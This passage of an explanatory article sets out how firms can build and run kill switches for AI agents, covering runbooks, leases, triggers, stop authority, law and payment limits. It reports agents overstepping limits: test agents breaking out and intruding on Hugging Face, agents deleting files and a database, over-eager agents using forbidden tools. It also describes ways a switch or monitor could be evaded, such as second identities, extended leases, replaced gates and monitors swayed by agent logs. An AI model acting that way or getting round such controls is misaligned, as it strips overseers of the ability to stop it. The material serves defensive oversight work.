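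An unconfirmed branch also needs another route for the message. Once the relay had acknowledged the revocation, nothing prompted the sender to send it again. The simplest remedy is for each gate to check the stop record itself every few seconds. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gates and blocked a fifth of the operator's messages. With direct messages backed by an independent repair route, 0.9 unwanted calls per gate got through, compared with 50.5 when gates only polled a log. When they blocked half the messages, the repair route still kept unwanted calls below two per gate but exceeded the paper's limit on network traffic.

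### The runbook

The written procedure should fit on one page:

1. Choose the scope. If it isn't clear within a minute which agent is at fault, choose the next wider one.
2. Issue the stop and note the time.
3. Read the four confirmations. Treat any that is missing after ten seconds as a failure, and make that cut by hand.
4. Look at the receiving end, such as the supplier's order book and the sent-mail folder, for effects later than the time in step 2. If new ones keep appearing, a path is still open, whatever the console shows.
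5. Close the paths that the switch doesn't cover. Freeze the company card and call the vendor that hosts the cartridge sub-agent.
6. Copy the memory of the frozen processes, then kill them.
7. Give the agent's owner a list of the effects that got through and of those whose outcome is unknown.
8. Leave the stop record in place. Clearing it is a separate decision.

If the switch fails, the responder makes the cuts by hand. They close the gate first because it covers every known path to an effect, wherever the request comes from. Next they revoke credentials, because revocation is often the slowest cut and can run while they do the rest. Then they block new starts, cut off the network and stop the process. If the agent is destroying local files, the responder freezes it before making the other cuts.

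### How much one command should stop

A wide stop halts sub-agents that nobody listed, but it also halts agents that are working properly. IT Brew notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and people hesitate to press a switch that might do that.

A firm can settle much of this in advance by comparing the cost per minute of halting all its agents with the cost per minute of letting a runaway agent continue. If halting all twenty agents costs €50 a minute in delayed work and the runaway agent is costing €200 a minute, the responder should stop them all and release the healthy ones while looking for the faulty one. If the other agents serve customers and halting them costs €500 a minute, it is cheaper to leave them running during the search, unless the runaway agent could do something irreversible in the meantime. Smaller groups make the choice easier, and in the same article Brian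 Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends dividing agents into local groups, each of which the firm can manage through its existing cloud controls.

A team can handle some problems without killing the agent. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework, proposes a ladder of responses that starts with slowing individual tool calls, then moves to pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources, and finally an irreversible kill. It also proposes formal service levels for how reliably people can interrupt an agent. A team that adopts such a ladder has to measure the stopping time for each rung, because a pause and a kill may use different software.

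Stopping a single agent is harder when other work depends on the same sub-agent. Suppose the cartridge sub-agent also orders for the warehouse. Killing it would halt the warehouse's orders too, but if it keeps running, it may finish the stopped agent's orders. Zhu and Wang propose recording which authority each job runs under, so that the gate can refuse jobs that depend on the stopped agent while the warehouse's jobs continue. A job can move to another authority only after a fresh authorisation decision, so the sub-agent can't get a blocked order through by relabelling it.

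Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which it says lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* lists the same four levels. For the office-supplies agent, these would be one order, this morning's run, the agent itself (including tomorrow's run), and everything the firm runs on the platform. Another MuleSoft post gives three levels instead: a session, a type of agent and the whole fleet.

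MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, explains only how to stop an agent. The kill switch works only on gateways that the customer runs. It blocks the agent's identity at each *model proxy*, the gateway between agents and their models, but only where an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy. It compares identifiers character by character, so an agent with a second identity could presumably use that one to get through.

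Blocking the model also leaves retries and queued orders running, as it did at 9:10, which is a bigger limitation. MuleSoft claims elsewhere that a kill also revokes the agent's tokens at once and that other agents will refuse the killed agent's requests. Axios quotes the company as saying that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". The documentation doesn't describe either mechanism, so a buyer should test both.

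MuleSoft also offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop. In the office-supplies case, a soft stop might well have let the retry through. According to MuleSoft, a *restore* command returns the agent to its exact state before the freeze. This keeps the disruption from a false alarm small, but the command can't recall an order that has already reached the supplier.

### Leases

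A stop order can get lost, as it did behind the relay. With a lease, the agent still loses its permission if no renewal arrives. In a simple design, the gate asks the *permission store*, the database that holds the stop records, for a renewal every two seconds, and each renewal lets the gate release the agent's effects for five seconds. The store refuses the renewal if it has a stop record, and the lease runs out if the gate gets no reply.

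The renewal interval follows a rule in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing. The rule treats an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message, which allows for one lost message and some network delay.

The gate should count the five seconds from when it sends its request. If it counted from the reply, a slow network would lengthen the lease. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers that counts from sending and uses a *monotonic clock*, which measures elapsed time and is unaffected by changes to the time of day.

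In the worst case, the store renews the lease an instant before someone orders the stop, and the order never reaches the gate. The lease runs for its full five seconds, or 5.5 if the gate's clock is off by half a second. Just before it ends, the gate admits one more call, and the longest call takes three seconds:

worst case = lease + clock error + longest call = 5 + 0.5 + 3 = 8.5 seconds

This assumes that the gate checks the lease only when a call starts. If it checks again just before the commit point, the three seconds no longer count and the worst case is about 5.5 seconds. The supercomputer design instead subtracts a safety margin from the lease. With a margin of half a second, the gate would stop after 4.5 seconds by its own clock, and the worst case would be eight seconds.

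If the lease is checked only when a call starts, a long call can keep running well after the lease expires. If the cleanup that deleted 48,000 files ran as one 103-second command, it would have finished despite the check, and the worst-case stopping time would be 108.5 seconds. For tools like that, a supervisor program outside the agent has to freeze the process when the lease runs out. At 466 files a second, the cleanup would still delete about 2,600 files in 5.5 seconds.

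Renewal has to depend on something other than evidence that the agent is running, because a runaway agent is usually working very well. *ASP* treats any message from an agent as such evidence, and a single message restores an unreachable agent's status. That suits a status display, but a permission store that worked this way would give a killed agent its access back. In the supercomputer design, each machine sends a signed report on its own condition, and a bad report leads to removal instead of renewal.

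Leases also help with sub-agents that the firm can't count. If a sub-agent's lease, like a derived token, never outlasts its parent's, every sub-agent loses permission within seconds of its parent. The load is manageable. A thousand agents that each renew every two seconds need 500 renewals a second, about 150 times as many as with five-minute tokens. If each gate instead holds one lease for all the agents behind it, eight gates need only four renewals a second, and each reply can include the current list of stopped agents.

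### The price of failing closed

With leases, an outage of the permission store stops every agent. If the store is available 99.95% of the time, the agents are idle for about 22 minutes in a 30-day month. At 99.99%, they are idle for just over four minutes.

These figures assume one long outage. With renewals every two seconds, a gate normally has at least three seconds left on its lease, so shorter interruptions do no harm. If the 21.6 minutes came as 1,296 separate one-second interruptions, the agents would run almost without interruption. But renewals rarely depend on the store alone. If a renewal also needs a login service and a network link, each available 99.95% of the time and failing independently, the idle time rises to about 65 minutes.

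Keeping several copies of the store reduces outages, but it can delay the stop. A copy that is three seconds behind may renew a lease for an agent that someone has just stopped, which adds three seconds to the worst-case stopping time. A copy that loses contact with the others has to stop granting leases, so agents will still be idle some of the time.

For the office-supplies agent, 22 idle minutes a month cause practically no harm. Where waiting does cause harm, the firm should decide in advance what happens during an outage and have ordinary software with fixed rules carry out that plan. A setting that lets agents carry on when the store is down would allow anyone to disable the kill switch by taking the store offline.

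### What "unalterable" can mean

Nobody can build a switch that no one can alter, because whoever owns the server can replace it. A firm that calls its switch unalterable can reasonably mean that it follows four rules:

- No agent's identity can write to the switch, its code or its policy.
- One person can stop an agent, but it takes two to re-enable one or to change the switch.
- The log is *append-only*: people and programs can add entries but can't edit or delete them.
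- The switch has its own accounts, its own network path and its own login.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an architecture with a similar boundary for agents that modify themselves. Its controls run under a different administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, on a separate host. The agent may ask for permission but can't change the policy, the audit log, its own resource limits or the shutdown channel.

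"Policy" has to include settings such as the lease length and the list of exceptions, as well as the list of stopped agents. Extending the lease from five seconds to five hours would disable the switch without changing its code, and adding an agent to the exceptions would do the same for that agent. Either change should require two people.

The second rule is stricter about restarting an agent than stopping it because a mistaken stop usually wastes only some time, while a mistaken restart allows whatever the agent does next. One person still has to prove who they are before stopping an agent. Perez observes that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks is as easy to take over as to stop. Approvals need the same identity check. *Stop Means Stop* leaves it to the firm to verify that a decision sent to the gate came from the operator, and without that check, an agent able to send such a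 decision could approve its own refunds.

MuleSoft says its product writes a *hash-chained* record of each kill. Every entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain. Somebody who controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. To guard against this, the switch should regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere its administrators can't alter it, such as an auditor's mailbox.

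### Insiders

An administrator who can create accounts can create one to act as the second approver, so the two-person rule also has to apply to adding approvers, and the approvers should come from different teams. The owner of the cloud account can still delete the server that runs the switch, but with leases, that would stop the agents within seconds. Someone trying to keep an agent running would have much more success replacing the gate with a version that ignores leases, so the gate's code needs the same protection as the switch.

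The firm can claim that no single insider can weaken the switch, but two approvers acting together can still change anything. The log makes such changes harder to hide, provided that someone outside their teams reads it.

### Agents with code-review rights

Many firms let coding agents review and approve changes to software. If the switch's code is in a repository where they can do this, one person and one agent may count as two approvals, or two agents may approve each other's work. For changes to the switch, only approvals by people other than the author should count.

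OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent that finds an instruction in a repository to disable a security test. It recommends letting the agent propose a change but not merge it. That may not protect the switch enough, since a tired reviewer can approve a long proposal without noticing that one line raises the lease time. It seems safer to keep the switch in a repository that agents can't write to at all.

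An agent could disable the switch without touching its code, by changing a library that the gate loads, the program that installs new versions, or the configuration file that contains the gate's address. A build agent that can deploy software to every server can also deploy it to the switch's server. A firm can test for these weaknesses by using the agents' own credentials to try to write to each of these places and to the stop record. A "read-only" label on a settings page isn't sufficient evidence that agents can't write there, as the shared component store in OpenAI's July test showed.

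### Shared dependencies

If responders sign in through the firm's usual identity provider, nobody can use the switch during an outage at that provider, while the agents may keep working on tokens that are valid for another hour. At least two responders should have separate logins, with hardware keys, that work without the provider.

MuleSoft says customers can trigger its kill switch from Slack or Microsoft Teams. This is convenient, but customers need another way to stop an agent when the chat service is down. They should also keep the restore command out of chat if any agent can post there.

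The switch can disable itself if it shares infrastructure with the agents. If it runs in the same Kubernetes namespace, a pod quota of zero will prevent it from restarting after a crash. If it shares their subnet, the network block may cut its connection to the gate before the gate has confirmed the stop. A runaway agent that floods the firm's network with requests could also delay the stop order, unless the order travels by another path. The runbook shouldn't depend on the same systems either, so responders need a printed copy with the phone numbers of the card issuer and the agent vendors.

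## Deciding who or what triggers the stop

The runbook starts once somebody has decided to stop the agent. At the office-supplies firm, nobody considered stopping it until someone in accounts noticed the confirmation emails, eight minutes after the first wrong order. Software that counted orders might have stopped the agent sooner, but it would also stop it on some mornings when nothing was wrong. The firm has to choose which signals stop the agent automatically and which go to a person.

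### Signals that software can count

Jim Sherlock of ProCircular told IT Brew that firms could send agents' calls through a gateway and watch for sudden jumps in the call rate, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials. The gateway can track these itself, along with money spent and any attempt to reach a forbidden system. The settings below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Setting for the office-supplies agent | Likely false alarm | What it misses |
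|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | More than €1,000 in an hour | A large but genuine order before a holiday | A contract signed by email, which costs nothing today |
| Call rate | More than five orders in ten minutes | Restocking after a long weekend | A single disastrous call |
| Denied requests | Three refusals in five minutes | An expired token or a wrong permission setting | An agent that finds a credential that works |
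| Forbidden target | Any attempt to reach the payroll system | A mistake in the list of targets | Harm to systems the agent may use |

An attempt to reach a forbidden target is the clearest signal, because a properly working agent has no reason to make one. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security gives the example of a flight scheduler that tries to order computers. The gate would refuse that request even without the trigger, but the trigger also removes the rest of the agent's access before it tries something that the gate allows.

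The other three signals need thresholds, which are hard to set. PocketOS's agent reportedly met one credential mismatch before it deleted the database. A trigger set at three refusals would not have fired, and a trigger set at one would repeatedly stop healthy agents. Within about two seconds, a limit of 1,000 deletions would have stopped the agent that erased 48,000 files. The limit would also have interrupted the cleanup the developer had asked for, but confirming an intended deletion takes only a moment.

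Counting works badly when an agent goes wrong slowly. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies a stop. He cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. Some products use a language model to look for drift. JetStream's, for example, checks agents' reasoning and the messages they send each other against approved behaviour.

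Such monitors can detect things that no counter would, but Connor Tabarrok of the safety-testing company Equistamp warns in the same IT Brew article that they can also become targets, because an agent's logs may influence the monitor that reads them. They also miss some bad behaviour. Axios reported that in Anthropic's own test, monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A firm can use such a monitor in addition to fixed limits, but it shouldn't replace them.

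People can also set off a trigger on purpose. If three refused refunds stop a customer-service agent, anyone who discovers this can shut down the service by asking for three refunds they aren't entitled to. A trigger that outsiders can set off should therefore stop only their own session, unless it is set off in many sessions at once.

### When waiting costs more than a false stop

A firm should automate a stop when the signal is clear and waiting for a person costs more than stopping by mistake. It can compare the two over a year:

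automate if *R* × *W* > *F* × *S*

Here *R* is the number of real alarms, *W* is the loss while a person decides, *F* is the number of false alarms, and *S* is the cost of one false stop.

Suppose the office-supplies firm uses the call-rate trigger in the table. The agent runs on 250 mornings a year and goes wrong on two of them, and the trigger fires both times. It also fires on 4% of the 248 normal mornings, or about ten times a year. Even at 4%, about ten of the year's twelve alarms are false because normal mornings are so much more common.

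If a person takes ten minutes to respond, the agent can place ten more wrong orders at €200 each. Waiting costs €2,000 per real alarm, or €4,000 a year with two real alarms. If the software stops the agent at once, the ten false stops a year might each cost €60 in late deliveries and restarting, or €600 in total. The automatic stop is cheaper unless false alarms reach about 67 a year.

Whether a trigger should stop an agent automatically depends on the cost of a false stop. If mistakenly stopping a customer-service agent costs €1,000, ten false stops cost €10,000, and the trigger should call a person instead.

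The firm can measure *F* by running the trigger for a month or two without letting it stop anything. It can't measure *R* before the agent has gone wrong, so it is better to calculate the value of *R* at which the automatic stop breaks even. Here that is 0.3 times a year, or about once in three years. The formula leaves out rare disasters, which may justify an automatic stop even if it seems to cost too much compared with average losses.

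With 200 agents, a 4% false-alarm rate means about eight false stops every morning, and staff will soon look for ways to turn the trigger off. Requiring two signals at once would reduce the false stops. If spend and call rate each gave a false alarm on 4% of mornings, independently, both would do so on only 0.16% of mornings. But if each caught 90% of real problems, the pair would catch only 81%. The signals also aren't independent, since a busy morning raises both.

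A milder automatic response usually works better than a less sensitive trigger. The gate can hold all the agent's effects for ten minutes while a person looks, and the switch can then kill the agent if nobody has answered. A false alarm then delays the work by a few minutes. The forbidden-target trigger can skip the hold and kill the agent immediately.

OpenAI has adopted a slower version of this. According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule sensibly makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. But an agent placing a wrong €200 order every minute would cost the office-supplies firm €6,000 in that time, six times the loss it accepted. OpenAI says it is working toward fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems.

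### Signals that only a person notices

Orders for the wrong kind of paper may stay within every limit, so an employee, a customer or a supplier has to notice them and act.

People often don't press a stop button when they should. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. According to Perez, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. The man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but reminding staff where the button is takes little effort.

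Training and a clear duty may not be enough either. When a plane is badly positioned for landing, the rules require the pilot to break off and try again. Perez cites a finding that pilots do so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. A vague instruction to "stop the agent if something looks wrong" is likely to work less well than a written condition such as "stop the agent if two suppliers query an order on the same morning".

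### How often nobody stops the system

The incidents that Perez coded with two language models also show how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. They come from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which collects reported harms and near misses. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

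In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff acted in real time | 32 |

The figure for missed stops depends heavily on what counts as a stop. Perez did not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the case as having no stop.

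The choice of database also raises the figure, because it collects things that went wrong, and a quick stop that prevented harm would rarely make the news. Most of the entries concern false or harmful information, such as deepfakes and defamation, so the 80% is weak evidence about purchasing agents. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that acted with substantial autonomy. Somebody or something stopped 32% of those, compared with 18% of incidents involving the least autonomous systems, although Perez warns that autonomy was among the least reliably coded variables.

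The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents. Since most incidents had no stop, they would often have agreed by chance. Fixed rules and Perez's own judgement settled the disagreements. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed and changed five of them, so two models can make the same mistake. He generally resolved close calls against his own thesis, and doing the opposite would raise the share of incidents with no stop to about 86%.

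In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. This is probably the most relevant figure for a firm choosing its triggers. It may be too high, because the models often disagreed about whether a stop had been available, and Perez's rules placed many of the disputed cases in this group. Still, it suggests that having a switch doesn't ensure it will be used.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

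In July 2026 the victim of an attack by AI agents stopped it before the agents' owner knew about it. Perez and OpenAI's August technical report give the following sequence:

- 11–13 July: OpenAI agents under test reach the open internet and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detect the intrusion and stop it without knowing where it came from.
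- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces its finding.

Axios reported that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement itself, after it knew what to look for.

A firm may first learn of a problem with its agent from an outsider. A supplier that receives forty identical orders, for example, needs a phone number for someone who can stop the agent, not a general customer-service address. The agent's orders and emails could include that number and an identifier for the agent, so that whoever answers knows which agent to stop.

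### Killing the agent or steering it

CrowdStrike argues that a kill switch makes agents safer to use. According to Cybernews, its chief executive, George Kurtz, compares the company's kill switch to a car's airbags, which people need even though the car is designed not to crash. On this view, a firm can deploy more agents because it can stop them when something goes wrong.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga thinks the hard part is finding the right agent in time. Parnes accepts that brakes let people drive faster but replies that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". A firm must also be able to prove afterwards what the agent did. A WanAware survey reported by IT Brew gives this some support. Nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. WanAware sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the result.

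Kurtz and Parnes mostly discuss different parts of the stopping time. The office-supplies firm needed both a faster switch, which shortens propagation, and better monitoring, which shortens detection and decision.

Check Point, also a security company, questions whether killing an agent is usually the right response. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, the company says software should immediately stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked, for example by feeding it malicious instructions, because no person can react fast enough. But Check Point says a much more common problem is an agent that pursues its task too persistently. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it may use a tool it shouldn't, delete files or fetch data without permission.

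Check Point recommends *steering* for the over-eager agent. Software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer a safe alternative. Killing the agent would leave a software migration or a customer's request half-finished. Check Point also warns that people work around security controls that interrupt work too readily.

In Check Point's own experiment, steering agents by offering them a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and the steered agents finished their tasks almost as often as unprotected ones. ETN gives no figures and notes that this was a research setting, not a test of a commercial product. The experiment, as ETN describes it, compares steering with blocking single actions, not with killing the agent. It also measured protection against attacks, while Check Point recommends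 steering mainly for agents that nobody has attacked. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for adding suggestions to a gate's refusals, but not for deciding when to leave a misbehaving agent running.

Sorting agents by the cause of their behaviour is also risky. ETN gives the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of over-eager agents, since no outsider had hijacked them, but few people would want to steer hundreds of agents that were breaking into another company rather than stop them. Possible harm is a better guide, and a responder can usually judge it sooner than the cause. If the agent asks for a supplier that isn't on the list, the gate can refuse and suggest one that is. If it tries to access payroll, or keeps trying after several refusals, the firm should stop it and investigate the cause later.

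Phipps favours a narrow stop for a similar reason. He says a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop that wastes computing power than carrying out a cyberattack, and compares stopping every agent to shutting a whole factory because one machine has a fault. JetStream sells a product that isolates and restarts single agents. A spending limit on the model account would deal with many wasteful loops without a kill switch, provided the agent wasn't also placing orders.

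### Who may stop, and who answers for it

In older industries, who may stop a machine depends on how dangerous stopping it is. Anyone may press an escalator's red button. Shutting down an oil refinery abruptly is dangerous, so trained staff decide. Perez describes how, after a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. On railways, passengers can raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers check it.

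The office-supplies agent resembles the escalator, since a mistaken stop costs €60. Someone in accounts who sees a run of strange orders shouldn't have to find the head of purchasing first. An agent in the middle of moving a customer database is closer to the refinery, and there the employee should be able to alert a trained responder who can order the stop at once. A firm could allocate authority like this:

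| Who | May do without asking | Must tell immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Hold the effects of an agent that is safe to stop; report any other agent | The responder on duty |
| Responder on duty | Kill any agent, or all of them | The agent's owner and the managers whose work stops |
| Agent's owner | Kill their own agent | The responder on duty |
| Monitoring software | Carry out the stops that the firm has approved in writing | The responder on duty and the agent's owner |

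The owner learns about a stop but can't veto it. Owners know best what a stop will interrupt, but they also have the most to lose from it, and they may be asleep. A firm that wants to use their knowledge should record it in the inventory beforehand.

Everyone who can trigger the stop should do so with the switch rather than a chat message to the agent, because the switch checks who they are. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

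When the agent is part of purchased software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer can trigger the stop. The contract can give either of them that authority, and it should also set how quickly the vendor must tell the customer about a stop. A customer who doesn't know may spend hours looking for a fault in its own systems.

When someone stops an agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong, the firm should bear the cost and not blame the person who pressed the button. Perez notes that legal scholars call a person blamed in this way a "liability sponge", because they soak up the blame without having had real control. If a firm reprimands an accounts clerk for one false alarm, everyone else in the office will wait longer next time. London's railway byelaws draw a similar line by fining only people who set off an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

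Whoever set the trigger, usually the agent's owner, is responsible for repeated false stops and should review every false alarm and every case where the trigger should have fired but didn't. The responder should also have to explain a decision not to stop the agent. If people only have to defend decisions to stop it, they will learn to avoid stopping it.

### What the law requires

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly provide for suspending a service or ending somebody's right to use it. Perez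 doesn't claim the list is complete, and he left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, that now also cover AI.

Two provisions of the EU AI Act matter most to a firm that runs agents, and both apply only to systems the act classes as high-risk. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state.

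Article 26(5) requires the *deployer*, the firm that uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, for example to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

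An EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems, according to *The National Law Review*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that orders paper is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably would.

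The act does not say who inside the firm may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may run again. Perez also points out that the provider writes the instructions, while the deployer gets no independent means of discovering the risks it must act on. A firm with a high-risk system can fill part of this gap by writing down in advance what it will treat as a reason to suspend the system. Its runbook also needs the contact details of the provider and the authority.

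The United States has no comparable federal law. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9917, would create one for developers of the most powerful models. It would apply only to companies that offer others a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

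After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

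Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer might argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the breach, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Even then, the bill would apply only if the model belonged to a system that the company offered to others.

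Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to the whole approach in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government would be very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough against a cyberattack, and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only the required minimum. The objection about speed seems strong, since the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred and consult other officials before issuing an order. It is weaker against the duty to build the controls, because companies could use them without an order.

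Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. The current Congress ends in January. IT Brew reported that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

Even if H.R. 9917 became law, the office-supplies firm would not have to build a kill switch. The law would affect the firm mainly as a customer, because an emergency order could cut off the model its agent uses, much as the June directive did with Fable 5. The developer would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable", so the firm might not learn of the order until its agent stopped responding.

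## Purchasing agents

When someone stops a purchasing agent, some of its orders will exist only as requests in the harness, some will be with a supplier, and some may already be out for delivery. The switch can drop the requests by itself. The rest need a phone call, a refund or a return, so the responder has to know what stage each order has reached.

### One order, from request to refund

Suppose the gate lets through the office-supplies agent's order for €200 of paper from supplier B. At checkout, the supplier asks the firm's *card issuer*, the bank or company that provided the card, to approve €200. This is called *payment authorisation*. The issuer reserves the money but doesn't pay it yet. The supplier collects it later (*capture*), often when the goods leave the warehouse. If the firm then sends the paper back, the supplier pays a refund.

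For a card purchase, the commit point is the authorisation. Before then, the firm can hold back the order or have the issuer decline the charge. Afterwards, only the supplier can cancel the order and release the reserved money. Freezing the card blocks new purchases, but the supplier can generally still collect an amount the issuer has already approved.

| Stage | What the firm can still undo | Who has to act |
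|---|---|---|
| Request in the harness, on hold or in the firm's queue | Everything, if the gate covers the path | The firm |
| Order sent, payment not yet authorised | The payment, if the issuer declines it in time | The card issuer; the supplier deletes the order |
| Payment authorised (commit point) | Nothing by itself, but the supplier can cancel and release the money | The supplier |
| Payment captured | Nothing by itself, but the supplier can cancel and refund | The supplier |
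| Goods shipped | The purchase, less any return costs, if the supplier accepts returns | The firm's warehouse staff and the supplier |
| Refund on its way | Nothing needs undoing | Nobody; the stop should leave it alone |

Many firms buy *on account*, meaning the supplier delivers first and invoices later. The commit point then comes earlier, normally when the supplier accepts the order, because acceptance usually forms a contract. The firm still has its money, but refusing to pay would breach the contract rather than cancel the order. A card freeze has no effect on these orders, so only the gate can stop them in time.

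A badly planned stop can also make the cleanup harder. If the firm closes the card instead of freezing it, refunds may take longer to arrive. If the agent shares a supplier login with the purchasing staff, revoking it locks out the people who need to cancel the orders, so at least one employee should have a separate login at every supplier.

### Limits on what the agent can buy

Each agent should have its own payment credential, such as a *virtual card*, a card number the issuer creates for a particular use. The responder can then freeze one agent's card without affecting the others, and the card statement shows which agent made each purchase even if the harness kept no record. With separate cards, the accounts team could also have found the cartridge sub-agent at 9:10 by checking the list of cards.

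The card issuer can enforce limits on each purchase and on daily spending. It checks each charge before approving it, so the limits work even when the agent has bypassed the gate. They apply only to that card, not to bank transfers or orders on account. Some sellers, such as hotels, may also collect more than the amount they first asked the issuer to approve. Replacing the card may not stop subscription charges, because the card network may pass the new number to sellers that charge it regularly. The firm therefore has to cancel the subscriptions as well.

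A list of approved suppliers restricts whom the agent can pay. It is weak protection on a marketplace, because approving the marketplace may let the agent buy from thousands of sellers. If the order data identifies the seller, the gate should check the seller's name too.

The gate should hold every large order, and the first order with any new supplier, until a person approves it. An existing supplier whose bank details change should count as new, since changed details are a common trick in invoice fraud. The size limit should apply to each supplier's daily total as well as to each order. Otherwise an agent could split a €900 order into two of €450, perhaps only because the supplier's form limits the quantity, and neither would reach the firm's €500 threshold. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For an order,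 the reviewer needs to see the amount, the recipient, the delivery address and whether the order renews automatically.

For orders already sent, the firm needs a *cancellation queue*, a list kept outside the agent of every order that a supplier might still cancel, with the supplier's order number and the cancellation deadline. When someone stops the agent, a person should first remove the genuine orders from the list, unless the next deadline is only minutes away. Software with fixed rules can then send the cancellations, starting with the earliest deadline. The software needs its own identity, because the gate will now block anything from the agent.

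### Payment schemes for agents

Several companies now offer payment credentials with such limits built in. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard announced in September 2025. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The user signs a *mandate*, a digital permission that can specify the sellers, the items, the highest price, a total budget and how often the agent may buy. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a second mandate for that exact purchase. A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, checks the purchase against the user's limits before releasing a payment token, and the seller and its payment processor make further checks. All these checks must run in ordinary code, not in a language model.

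AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The documentation's sample mandate lasts an hour, which is a long time for a runaway agent. Withdrawing a mandate early is harder to plan for. The documentation recommends that the shopping agent let users manage active mandates, but it leaves management from an external wallet outside the standard. None of its four general error messages is for a mandate that the user has withdrawn.

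A firm can get around this by controlling the agent's signing key. The user's mandate works only with that key, so if the gate holds it, a stop can end all signing. Purchases the gate has already signed may still go through. AP2 allows providers to invalidate payment tokens they have issued if an agent tries to spend the same mandate twice, but doesn't require them to.

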